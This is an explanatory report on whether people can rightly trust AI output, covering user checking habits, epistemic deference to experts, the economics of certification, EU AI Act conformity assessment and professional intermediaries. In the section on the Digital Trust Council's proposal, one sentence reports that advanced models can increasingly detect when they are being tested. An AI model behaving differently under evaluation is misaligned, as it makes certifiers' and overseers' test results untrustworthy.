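Users may be more diligent than these arguments suggest. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, using a sample that matched the US census on age, sex, ethnicity, region and income. The team came from Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that makes public-service advertising. Seventy per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does, so ignorance of the problem is not the main difficulty.

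The survey also produced an encouraging figure, that 75% of people check AI output at least some of the time. This represents 669 of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking. Those 669 people are 45% of the full sample of 1,503, but 553 people in the sample didn't use generative AI and so had nothing to check. Only 117 people, or 13% of the 890, said they always checked. About a quarter described comparing results with other sources.

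The reasons people gave partly support each of the three arguments. Some respondents said they had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool, which is how calibration debt would look to the user. Eleven per cent checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach fails when errors are hard to spot. People who know little about a subject will have that difficulty with more errors. Others said that checking took too long, and one said that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

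Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. Helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by four to one for "Verify the results" and by 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to explain how to check. Google has an interest in notices that don't put people off its products, and a popular notice isn't necessarily an effective one. Still, the advice fits what respondents asked for, since several wanted to know how often AI is wrong and on which subjects, and general warnings don't include this information.

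All of this is self-report, and people may describe the habits they think they ought to have. Records of behaviour are less flattering. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary above the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one.

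Searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, which might explain part of the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which gives the same percentages, reports that the differences remained after controlling for key features of the query, though it makes no claim about cause. The 1% figure also includes many searches that nobody needed to check, such as those for a film's running time.

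People don't click on references much, even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked students to assess answers from nine chatbots and recorded what they did with the references. The highest click rate for any chatbot was about 12%, and satisfaction with the answers was generally high. The study had only 12 students, so it is weak evidence on its own.

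The conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed show more scepticism. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim and received a relevant reply. The records can't show whether someone opened a link or consulted another website, and they exclude people who read an answer and left. The scepticism was also unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer in more than 70% of the exchanges. Yazan and colleagues found a similar divide between people who constantly checked and people who never did.

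Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced a document, code or another finished product, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic acknowledges that users may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the chat. If they didn't, a polished appearance made them less alert to omissions, which are already the hardest errors to notice.

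The survey and the logs are consistent, because the survey counts people who say they check answers, while the logs count how often people check. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say that she checks some of the time. How often she checks matters more for safety, and it matters most that she checks when the answer is wrong.

### Where users can still judge for themselves

Defenders of interfaces can reply that the woman needs to judge the answer in front of her, not a failure rate. This is true when checking takes little effort and she can settle the matter by consulting a text. Otherwise, she has to rely on her own knowledge and time. She also has to choose which answers to check. She usually has some idea of how much a mistake would hurt her, but the likelihood of a mistake depends on the failure rate for questions of that kind, which she can't learn alone.

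A user might learn about a system's reliability from other people. If 3,000 users each checked one answer to a similar question, they would collect in a day the evidence that would take her three years. Colleagues and online forums already share such experience, and it can warn her about common faults. But it is a poor measure of reliability, because people are more likely to talk about a spectacular failure than about the many routine successes before it. Users who trust a system because everyone else does add nothing to the evidence. To turn scattered experience into a failure rate, someone has to define failure, record the successes and separate the results by model version. Users are unlikely to manage this without an organisation.

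Many tasks also give immediate feedback. Code crashes, a spreadsheet total is absurd, or directions lead to the wrong place. In Biswas and Lin's data, 14.0% of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help were among the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One plausible reason is that technical failures are hard to miss, although the two groups of users may differ in other ways. The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments also improved when they had a score to learn from. But this feedback covers only what the user happens to test, so a program can run perfectly and still leave a customer's data open to theft.

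The argument from feedback therefore applies to failures that are rare, delayed or invisible, but not to common errors that show up at once. Users lack the time to check everything, but they can still check the few answers where a mistake would be serious and a source is available. The argument from expertise is the hardest to answer, because even with a whole day to spare and a perfect memory of every earlier answer, the woman would still not know which question about her chest pain the chatbot should have asked.

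## The case for relying on institutions instead

A doctor would know which question the chatbot should have asked about the woman's chest pain. People rely on expert knowledge they don't have whenever they take a prescription drug. If that is reasonable, the woman may not need to judge an AI system herself, as long as someone competent has judged it and her reliance depends on what they found.

### Why it can be rational to defer

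Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her evidence shows only that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. She may be unable to carry out that inquiry, assess its results or even understand them, but Hardwig still counted her belief as rational. Otherwise, he argued, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society came to know more.

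Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50.

Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A layperson may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether they are good. He accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He also held that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Both qualifications matter for AI, because a developer has a stake in its own chatbot, and a certifier that just repeats the developer's claims has not investigated them itself.

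The philosopher Thomas Grundmann goes further and holds that a layperson who learns what an authority believes should set aside her own reasoning on the matter. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) objects that this framing fits too easily with the idea of a natural ranking of people by intelligence. The case for institutions doesn't need such a strong claim. A patient can defer to a cardiologist about chest pain and still know relevant facts that he may not, such as that she is about to board a long flight.

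A novice still has to find the right expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had paid too little attention to the reasons a novice can have for trusting one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound. She may notice that one expert answers every point while the other doesn't, which is some sign of expertise. But Goldman warned that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are.

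This warning is especially relevant to chatbots, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their numbers add nothing to his credibility. Similarly, if the woman asks three chatbots that learned from much the same text, their agreement may be worth little more than one answer. She can't check enough answers by herself to establish a chatbot's track record. Her best remaining evidence is an assessment by people who know the field, which a certificate for an AI system provides much as a professional credential does.

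The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argued that a person can rely on some checks without knowing about them. In *Testimonial Knowledge in Early Childhood, Revisited* (2008), he gave the example of young children, who believe much of what they hear but can still learn from it because the adults around them watch over what they are told. Monitoring of the eye tool can do the same for the woman at the clinic, though she still depends on the people who carry it out. Grygieńć (2021) argues that Hardwig's problem has no convincing solution, only ways around it, and monitoring is one of these.

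The monitoring therefore has to be real. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is the wrong goal, because trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. On her view, institutions should first become trustworthy and then give people evidence for judging whether they have succeeded. A campaign that made people trust chatbots more without improving the chatbots would do harm.

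### Knowles and Richards on public trust

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) makes this argument about AI. It focuses on the public, meaning non-technical people who often encounter AI without knowing it. For example, someone whose bank uses a model to screen loan applications is subject to AI but doesn't use it, and may never see an interface.

Knowles and Richards began with a model that divides trust into three stages. A person forms a belief about whether a system is capable, well-intentioned and principled, decides whether to accept the risk of trusting it, and then acts on that decision. The outcome informs her later beliefs. They argued that the public can't carry out any of these stages properly.

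People can't form sound beliefs about each AI system because assessing one takes expertise and continued attention, and they don't have enough of either for the growing number of systems that affect them. They also can't learn from results if they don't know that AI was involved. They can't make sound decisions about risks they don't understand, and some questions go beyond personal risk. Deciding whether AI is good for society is very different from deciding whether to rely on a colleague. Finally, people often can't act on their distrust because they have no choice. A loan applicant can't meaningfully refuse the bank's model, so her distrust puts no pressure on the bank or the developer to improve it.

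Knowles and Richards concluded that people need to be able to trust the wider system of rules and enforcement, which they called "AI-as-an-institution". In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compared this to food, aviation and medicines, which he said people don't routinely worry about because they trust a system that regulates them and punishes breaches of safety.

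To describe what such a system needs, they used three terms from the sociologist Anthony Giddens:

- Signification is the shared meaning of symbols, such as the white coat that marks a doctor. For AI, it would include agreement on what "fair" means and what evidence would show it.
- Legitimation is the set of norms that members of an institution must follow, which visible penalties reinforce.
- Domination is power over things and people, such as an auditor's authority to examine a system and stop its use.

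Trust in an institution depends partly on whether its norms, symbols and enforcement support one another. Norms lose legitimacy if nobody punishes violations, and a symbol that everyone interprets differently conveys little. People must also see that the enforcers have real power and that the system limits how they use it.

Documentation connects the three. Developers would record how they had tested a system, what data it had learned from and what they intended it for, in a form that outside auditors could compare with legal and ethical standards. Auditors' decisions would form something like case law, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable systems. Knowles and Richards did not expect the public to read any of this. Knowles warned that documentation written for the public could become another set of terms and conditions that nobody reads. Richards worked for IBM, which had developed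 a form of this documentation, so he had some stake in the proposal.

Knowles and Richards claimed that explaining to the public how an AI system works can erode trust, because it may imply that people have to understand the system to be safe, when the institution should have made this unnecessary. They offered no data for this claim. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues seem to contradict it, since explanations made people more likely to accept AI answers, but they don't settle the matter because they measured reliance on particular answers, not confidence that someone was overseeing the system. Knowles and Richards also wanted people to be able to challenge AI, including in court. They argued that a record of who judged the system good enough, and why, is more useful to someone contesting a decision than a simplified account of how the system works.

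They differed from O'Neill in emphasis. They thought it a mistake to make AI trustworthy without caring whether the public believed it was, because trying to earn trust forces organisations to improve. This is plausible only if somebody can tell real improvement from good publicity, and since they argue that the public can't, the auditors would have to.

### From the public to willing users

Unlike the loan applicant, the woman with the chatbot chose to use it, knows that it is AI and can stop at any time. The argument from action is therefore much weaker in her case. If enough users left a bad product, its developer would have a reason to improve it, but users would leave only over failures they noticed.

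The argument from belief applies almost unchanged to someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about her health, because that choice doesn't give her medical knowledge or a reliable estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong. The argument from decision applies in part, since she knows how a mistake could harm her but not how likely one is. An institution could therefore help her decide whether a chatbot is good enough for health questions at all, but not whether a particular answer is right.

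### How much a certificate is worth

A certificate is evidence of quality only if a bad system would have been less likely to get it. Suppose half of all systems of some kind are reliable, and a certifier passes 95% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it passes 475 reliable ones and 50 unreliable ones. The probability that a certified system is reliable is then 475/525, or 0.90. In general:

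P(reliable | certified) = rs ÷ [rs + (1 − r)u]

Here r is the share of all systems that are reliable, s is the share of reliable systems that pass, and u is the share of unreliable systems that pass. If the certifier passes 60% of unreliable systems, the result falls to 0.61. If it passes every system, the result is 0.50, which is what the woman would have assumed without a certificate.

The table shows how the result also depends on the systems that developers submit.

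| Certifier | 10% of systems reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (passes 10% of unreliable systems) | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lax (passes 60% of unreliable systems) | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Passes everything | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When most systems are good, even a certifier that passes everything will have a respectable record, so the success of certified systems is weak evidence that the certifier is doing its job. How often it rejects the bad systems submitted to it is better evidence.

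A second certificate helps only if the second certifier assesses the system independently. If half of all systems are reliable, a certificate from one strict certifier raises the probability that a system is reliable to 0.90, and a second from an equally strict certifier whose errors are independent raises it to 0.99. If the second certifier copies the first, the probability stays at 0.90, for the same reason that the guru's followers add nothing to his credibility.

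Even a reliable system makes mistakes. Suppose reliable systems give the right answer 95% of the time and unreliable ones 70%. Choosing a system with the strict certificate raises the woman's chance of a right answer from 82.5% to about 93%. This is a large gain for almost no effort, but about 7% of the answers will still be wrong, and the certificate doesn't help her identify them.

### Conditions for institutional warrant

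The calculation assumes that the certifier has the competence and access to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, and that it acts on what it finds. A certifier that depends on developers for its income may pass systems it has doubts about, which is a form of capture. But independence can limit access. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, cite arguments that outside auditors may lack access to internal information, while companies often don't publish the findings of internal audits.

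The certificate must also cover the way the tool is used. A data security certificate is no evidence that a chatbot gives good medical advice. Knowles and Richards pointed out that a system can be untrustworthy even if a component works perfectly, and that people can sometimes correct for a biased component. The woman needs to know that the eye tool works with her clinic's camera, staff and patients.

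Certificates also go out of date. WIK's *Trust in data processing*, a German study of quality marks for businesses, describes a seal as verification that a product or organisation met certain criteria on a specific date. Suppose each update to an AI system makes 5% of the reliable systems unreliable and never repairs an unreliable one. After six updates without retesting, the 0.90 from the strict certificate falls to 0.67, not much better than the lax certifier's 0.61. To keep certificates accurate, someone has to keep testing the systems and be able to withdraw certificates.

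Losing certification must hurt the developer, or the developer will have little reason to fix the fault. Sanctions can also raise the share of reliable systems among those submitted for certification, because developers will submit fewer bad products if they expect to lose money on them.

Finally, a user choosing between products needs a signal she can understand. WIK found 49 seals and certificates that might be relevant to small and medium-sized businesses in Germany. Some rested on complex and costly assessments, while the quality of others was impossible to judge at first sight. If the strict and the lax certifier each assess half of the market and their marks look the same, a system with either mark has a 0.73 probability of being reliable. The strict certifier's work is then partly wasted, because buyers can't tell that its mark is better evidence of reliability. The University of Sydney's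 *Time for Trust?* notes that those who vouch for others can themselves be distrusted, so users also need some reason to trust the certifier.

### Whether endorsements change people's judgments

Some people name official approval as a reason to trust AI. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 lay people in the Vancouver area about AI tools for estimating house prices, predicting diabetes, driving cars and identifying birds. When asked what would help them decide whether to trust the tools, most wanted to know how accurate the tools had been in tests. One participant said the accuracy figure would be enough for a medical prediction because they couldn't judge the reasoning behind it. Others mentioned the company's reputation or wanted someone to be liable for the result.

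The participant who spoke of government approval said that support from a health authority such as Health Canada or the FDA would give a tool "more legitimacy", and later assumed that Health Canada had backed the diabetes tool's recommendations. This is only one person's view of an imaginary product, but it suggests that unapproved tools could benefit from a regulator's reputation if people assume the regulator has approved every medical tool on sale.

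Experiments give mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A certification label increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially in high-stakes cases such as hiring. Interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. They thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but worries about performance were harder for it to address. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the same people responded with and without the label, which may have made its purpose obvious.

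Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but trust did increase among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This fits the institutional account, but people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had formally verified the system, although they understood these least.

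Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. One group had an automated adviser with no further information. A second was told that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser's processes as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their investment preferences. A comparison group had a certified human adviser. The assurances made almost no difference to trust or to how much people invested, though how well people felt they understood the adviser varied across groups. The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser, but only descriptively.

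Participants' trust then changed substantially when they learned whether an investment had succeeded or failed. A single result is poor evidence about an adviser. If good advisers succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 50%, one success raises the probability that an adviser is good from 0.50 to only about 0.55. Still, participants had some reason to give the assurances little weight, because neither unbiased processes nor respect for a client's preferences guarantees a good return, which is what an investor mostly wants.

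What people say they value may also differ from what influences them. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier survey data in which about 71% of investors with robo-adviser experience called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that labels stop making a difference once a system seems trustworthy enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) draws on this idea and concludes that labels do not always increase trust.

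The wording of an endorsement can also change impressions without improving judgment. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before assessing three scenarios involving automotive AI. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgments of the scenarios, but it led them to see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

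These results count against the expectation that good regulation will reliably produce public trust. *Regulating for trust* (2023) examines 16 factors that affect trust in AI and automation, and argues that regulation can influence some of them much more than others. The experiments also tested only whether labels raise trust, not whether people trust a deserved label more than an undeserved one, which matters most for warrant.

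However, institutions can protect people without persuading them of anything. A regulator can keep a bad eye tool off the market, and a clinic can refuse to buy it. The woman is safer even if she has never heard of the regulator. This protection depends on how well the institution tells good products from bad ones and on its power to remove the bad ones. A voluntary label on a chatbot protects her much less, because unlabelled chatbots remain on sale and she has to notice the label, understand it and act on it.

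## How testing, certification and audits vouch for AI

To keep a bad eye tool off the market, a regulator needs an agreed definition of a bad tool, a way to check whether a tool fits it, and the power to stop sales. European product law has long provided all three for toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends the same procedure to some AI systems.

### From standard to withdrawal

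Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines each step of the procedure, which starts with legal requirements that standards organisations turn into technical specifications. For the eye tool, a standard might state which diseases it must detect, how many cases it may miss and which patients the developer must include in its tests. Someone then checks, in a conformity assessment, whether the tool meets the requirements. If it does, the developer puts the CE marking on it and can sell it. The developer must keep collecting evidence from clinics that use the tool, and a public market surveillance authority can intervene if something goes wrong. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also gets the tool back from clinics or disables it.

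An update requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. A developer can therefore have some future updates covered in advance. This is practical for software, but the assessor then has to judge versions that don't exist yet.

Under the Act, a national notifying authority vouches for the certifiers. It assesses firms that apply, designates those that qualify as "notified bodies" and monitors them afterwards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties each designation to particular technologies. It has separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for emerging types such as AI agents, so a firm qualified to assess the eye tool isn't automatically allowed to assess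 a chatbot. But the notifying authority doesn't examine the products themselves. If a notified body misjudges the eye tool, the mistake may come to light only when patients use it.

### Who assesses, and what they assess

In a self-declaration, or first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product and states that it meets the standard. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks the product, as when a clinic tries the eye tool on its own patients before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the only kind that can lead to certification, an independent body checks the product.

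Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed self-declaration for AI in *FactSheets* (2018). Their fact sheets are the kind of documentation that Knowles and Richards later wanted auditors to use. They pointed out that US law lets the makers of many consumer products declare compliance themselves, but requires an approved laboratory to test children's products. They thought compulsory outside checks suit mature industries, where people are confident that a product that meets the requirements is safe, but may stifle young industries. They accepted that suppliers who pick their own tests may choose flattering ones, so they proposed defining each measure precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results, which would make third-party testing unnecessary.

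This could work for software companies, the main intended customers, but a patient can't rerun the tests on an eye tool. IBM also sold AI services and had an interest in avoiding compulsory outside tests. The 16 practitioners in *Bridging the Communication Gap* disagreed about who should issue AI labels. Many wanted a central, independent authority but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried that an authority might be biased or open to bribery. Others preferred access to the test procedure so they could check the results themselves. Even these practitioners misread some of the sample labels. One thought a high "robustness" score meant the model rarely made things up, but the score measured resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

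An independent assessor may also examine how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for this, and a company can obtain a certificate showing that its policies, risk assessments, records and controls meet it. The certificate does not cover how well the company's products perform. The eye tool's developer could set an acceptable error rate, test the tool, record the result and keep its certificate, while selling a tool that misses disease in patients the tests left out.

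The test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust shows how the two kinds of certificate differ. If the eye tool got worse, it would fail its next performance test and lose a certificate based on performance, but the company would lose a certificate for its process only if it had also neglected its procedures. Process certification may therefore pass a large share of unreliable systems. Its advantage is that it covers how the company will develop later versions, whereas a performance certificate is good evidence only about the version tested.

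### The market for lemons

The economic case for certification goes back to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and stop selling. The average car then gets worse, and the price falls again.

Suppose hospitals would pay 100 for a reliable AI system and 40 for an unreliable one, in thousands of euros. A reliable system costs its developer 80 and an unreliable one costs 30. If half of all systems are reliable and hospitals can't tell which, they will pay at most

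0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

Developers of reliable systems would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market or build less reliable ones. Hospitals then expect every system to be unreliable, so they pay only 40. Nobody sells a reliable system, even though one would be worth 20 more to a hospital than it costs to make.

More generally, a hospital that thinks a system has probability q of being reliable will pay 40 + 60q. This covers the cost of a reliable system, which is 80, only if q is at least two-thirds. The strict certifier described earlier, whose mark implies a probability of 0.90, raises the price to about 94 and leaves up to 14 to pay for the assessment. The lax certifier's mark implies a probability of 0.61 and raises the price only to about 77, so developers of reliable systems still lose money. After six updates without retesting, hospitals will pay no more than the break-even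 price of 80 even for a system with the strict certifier's mark.

If developers know how good their own systems are, a certifier's strictness also affects who applies. A certificate could raise the price of an unreliable system by at most 60. The strict certifier passes one unreliable system in ten, so applying is worth at most 6 to the developer of such a system. A fee of 7 would deter these developers and still leave developers of reliable systems a profit. The lax certifier passes six unreliable systems in ten, so applying is worth up to 36, and no developer of a reliable system could afford a fee high enough to deter developers of unreliable ones.

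The argument applies only where buyers want reliability and can't judge it themselves. They don't need a certificate to find faults that show up within two weeks. If they choose mainly on price or convenience, a certificate won't make them pay more. The argument also fits hospitals and companies better than the woman with the chatbot, who may be using it for free.

### The Digital Trust Council's proposal

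*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI and proposes a new kind of certification. The Digital Trust Council published the paper in July, and one of the 17 authors is affiliated with the Council. The Council therefore has an interest in the idea, and the paper is best read as advocacy. The paper describes three gaps that keep trustworthy AI from being rewarded.

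The market gap is a lemons problem, in which companies that spend heavily on safety can't prove it to buyers and so can't charge more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argued that voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, litigants and competitors, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that keep quiet. In a survey they cited of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt their firm had expertise on the subject and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. This small survey supports the claim that investors struggle to judge AI companies, but it doesn't show that they would pay more for certified ones.

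The evaluation gap is that assessors mostly test a model's outputs before release and don't follow what happens to people afterwards. Testing the eye tool's outputs shows whether it reads images correctly, but not whether patients get treatment before they lose their sight, which also depends on the clinic's camera, staff and waiting list. Papakonstantinou and colleagues added that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable.

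The benefit gap is that existing schemes check systems for harm but not for benefit. A system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the US government's voluntary risk framework without helping anyone who uses it.

Under one proposal, independent certifiers would assess AI systems in use and award one of several tiers. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already collect, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit. The tiers are based on LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels. The model for getting companies to take part is SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing data security that became almost compulsory without any law because large customers began to demand it from suppliers. To guard against capture, certifiers would be independent of the AI industry and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and reviewers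 would periodically check whether different certifiers reached consistent results.

To show that nothing like this exists, they rated ten laws, standards and other schemes. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "strong" for assurance and for coverage of a system's lifecycle, but "none" for impact and for giving the market a signal. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored "strong" as a market signal. The ratings are the authors' judgements. The paper describes eight dimensions but prints scores for only seven.

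The proposal is weakest on evidence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that companies lack the necessary data by saying that leading AI developers already produce much of it. Their list includes monitoring logs and incident records, which concern systems in use. But it also includes pre-release evaluations and governance documents, kinds of evidence they find inadequate elsewhere in the paper. The lowest tier might therefore show little more than existing schemes do, and buyers might not notice which tier a product has reached.

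Evidence of benefit is also easier to define for some products than others. A hospital could compare how many patients lose their sight with and without the eye tool. For a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, someone would first have to decide which benefits count. Papakonstantinou and colleagues wanted the communities a system serves to help decide, but did not explain how that would work for a product almost anyone may use.

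They acknowledged that a certificate won't change much if buyers ignore it. They therefore wanted public purchasers, investors, insurers and regulators to take it into account, which would give developers a reason to seek certification even if ordinary users never noticed the label.

### What current rules require

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their use under one of eight headings, including biometrics, employment and essential services such as credit. Others are high-risk because they are products that already need third-party assessment under another law, as many medical devices do, or are safety components of such products.

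For seven of the eight headings, the text of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024) prescribes "internal control", which doesn't involve a notified body. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process is consistent with that documentation. The developer of a bank's loan-screening model can therefore declare it compliant before any outsider has examined it.

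Biometric systems are the exception. Under the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a developer may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied the official standards. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

If the eye tool is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, it goes through the procedure in medical device law, and the AI Act adds its own requirements to that procedure. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. The 2026 amendments give these bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Where another product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product, the manufacturer can still do so if the product includes AI, as long as it has applied standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

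None of these AI assessments is compulsory yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold to private employers for years without an assessment. Its developer would also have a reason not to make significant improvements to the design, since they would end the exemption.

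In the United States, a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme for Independent Verification Organizations, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues. The state will set objectives for safety and governance, and these organisations will assess whether AI systems meet them.

The newest federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single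 testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

The table compares the European rules, once they apply, with the accord.

| Arrangement | Who examines | What they examine | Who pays | What follows failure | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: hiring, credit and most other listed uses | The developer | Its own quality management and documentation | The developer | No lawful sale; withdrawal, recall or fines if the fault emerges later | CE marking |
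| AI Act: biometrics | The developer or a notified body | Quality management and documentation | The developer | The same | CE marking, with a notified body's number if one took part |
| AI Act: medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law specifies, often a notified body | The product, including the AI requirements | The developer | The same | The same |
| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | Whether the company's controls work | Presumably the company | The company promises to fix the problem; no penalty | No promise of publication |

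A developer that uses a notified body normally chooses and pays it, which gives the notified body a reason to be lenient. The CE marking looks almost the same whether a notified body or the developer did the assessment, so most users won't know how much scrutiny a product has had.

The woman's chatbot will probably need no conformity assessment. The AI Act classifies most systems by the purpose the developer states in its instructions, advertising and documentation. A general assistant offered without medical claims will normally fall outside the high-risk category, even if many people ask it about chest pain. The EU's AI Office can still investigate and fine the developer for breaking other rules in the Act. The office must publish its decisions against companies, so a user could at least learn about a proven violation.

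The White House accord applies to the companies behind several of the best-known chatbots, but its stated priorities are security threats. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that companies will monitor their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and prevent them from hacking into other systems. Auditors will assess whether those controls are "operating as intended". A company could pass such an audit even if its chatbot regularly told people having heart attacks to wait until morning to seek care.

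## Doctors, lawyers and other professionals as intermediaries

If the woman saw a doctor about her chest pain and the doctor used the same chatbot, someone with medical training would read its advice before she acted on it. The doctor could ask questions the chatbot had left out, examine her and overrule its advice. This makes the doctor a professional intermediary, a qualified person who stands between an AI system and the person affected and is accountable for the result.

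Professionals seem better equipped than ordinary users to check an AI tool's answers. Their training helps them recognise a wrong answer, and a licence is evidence of that training. Clients pay them for the time that checking takes. Professionals also use the same tool on many people. A clinic that put 60 eye scans a day through its tool would have 3,000 cases in ten weeks, whereas the woman would need almost three years to check that many answers.

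A doctor or lawyer also owes a duty to each client, and she can lose money or her licence if she breaches it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's legal fees over AI fabrications. The court also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Courts are sometimes more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations.

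### The learned intermediary

The maker of a product normally has to warn the people who use it. For prescription drugs, most American courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker meets this duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. A federal appeals court used the phrase in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* in 1966. Courts reason that the doctor understands technical warnings and can weigh the risks against the patient's history, and that the patient can't get the drug without the doctor's prescription.

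The learned intermediary doctrine protects drug makers only under certain conditions. Courts have declined to apply it to some mass vaccination programmes, in which no doctor made a decision about each patient. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to let drug makers that advertise directly to consumers rely on it automatically. A maker can also still be liable if it gives the doctor an inadequate warning.

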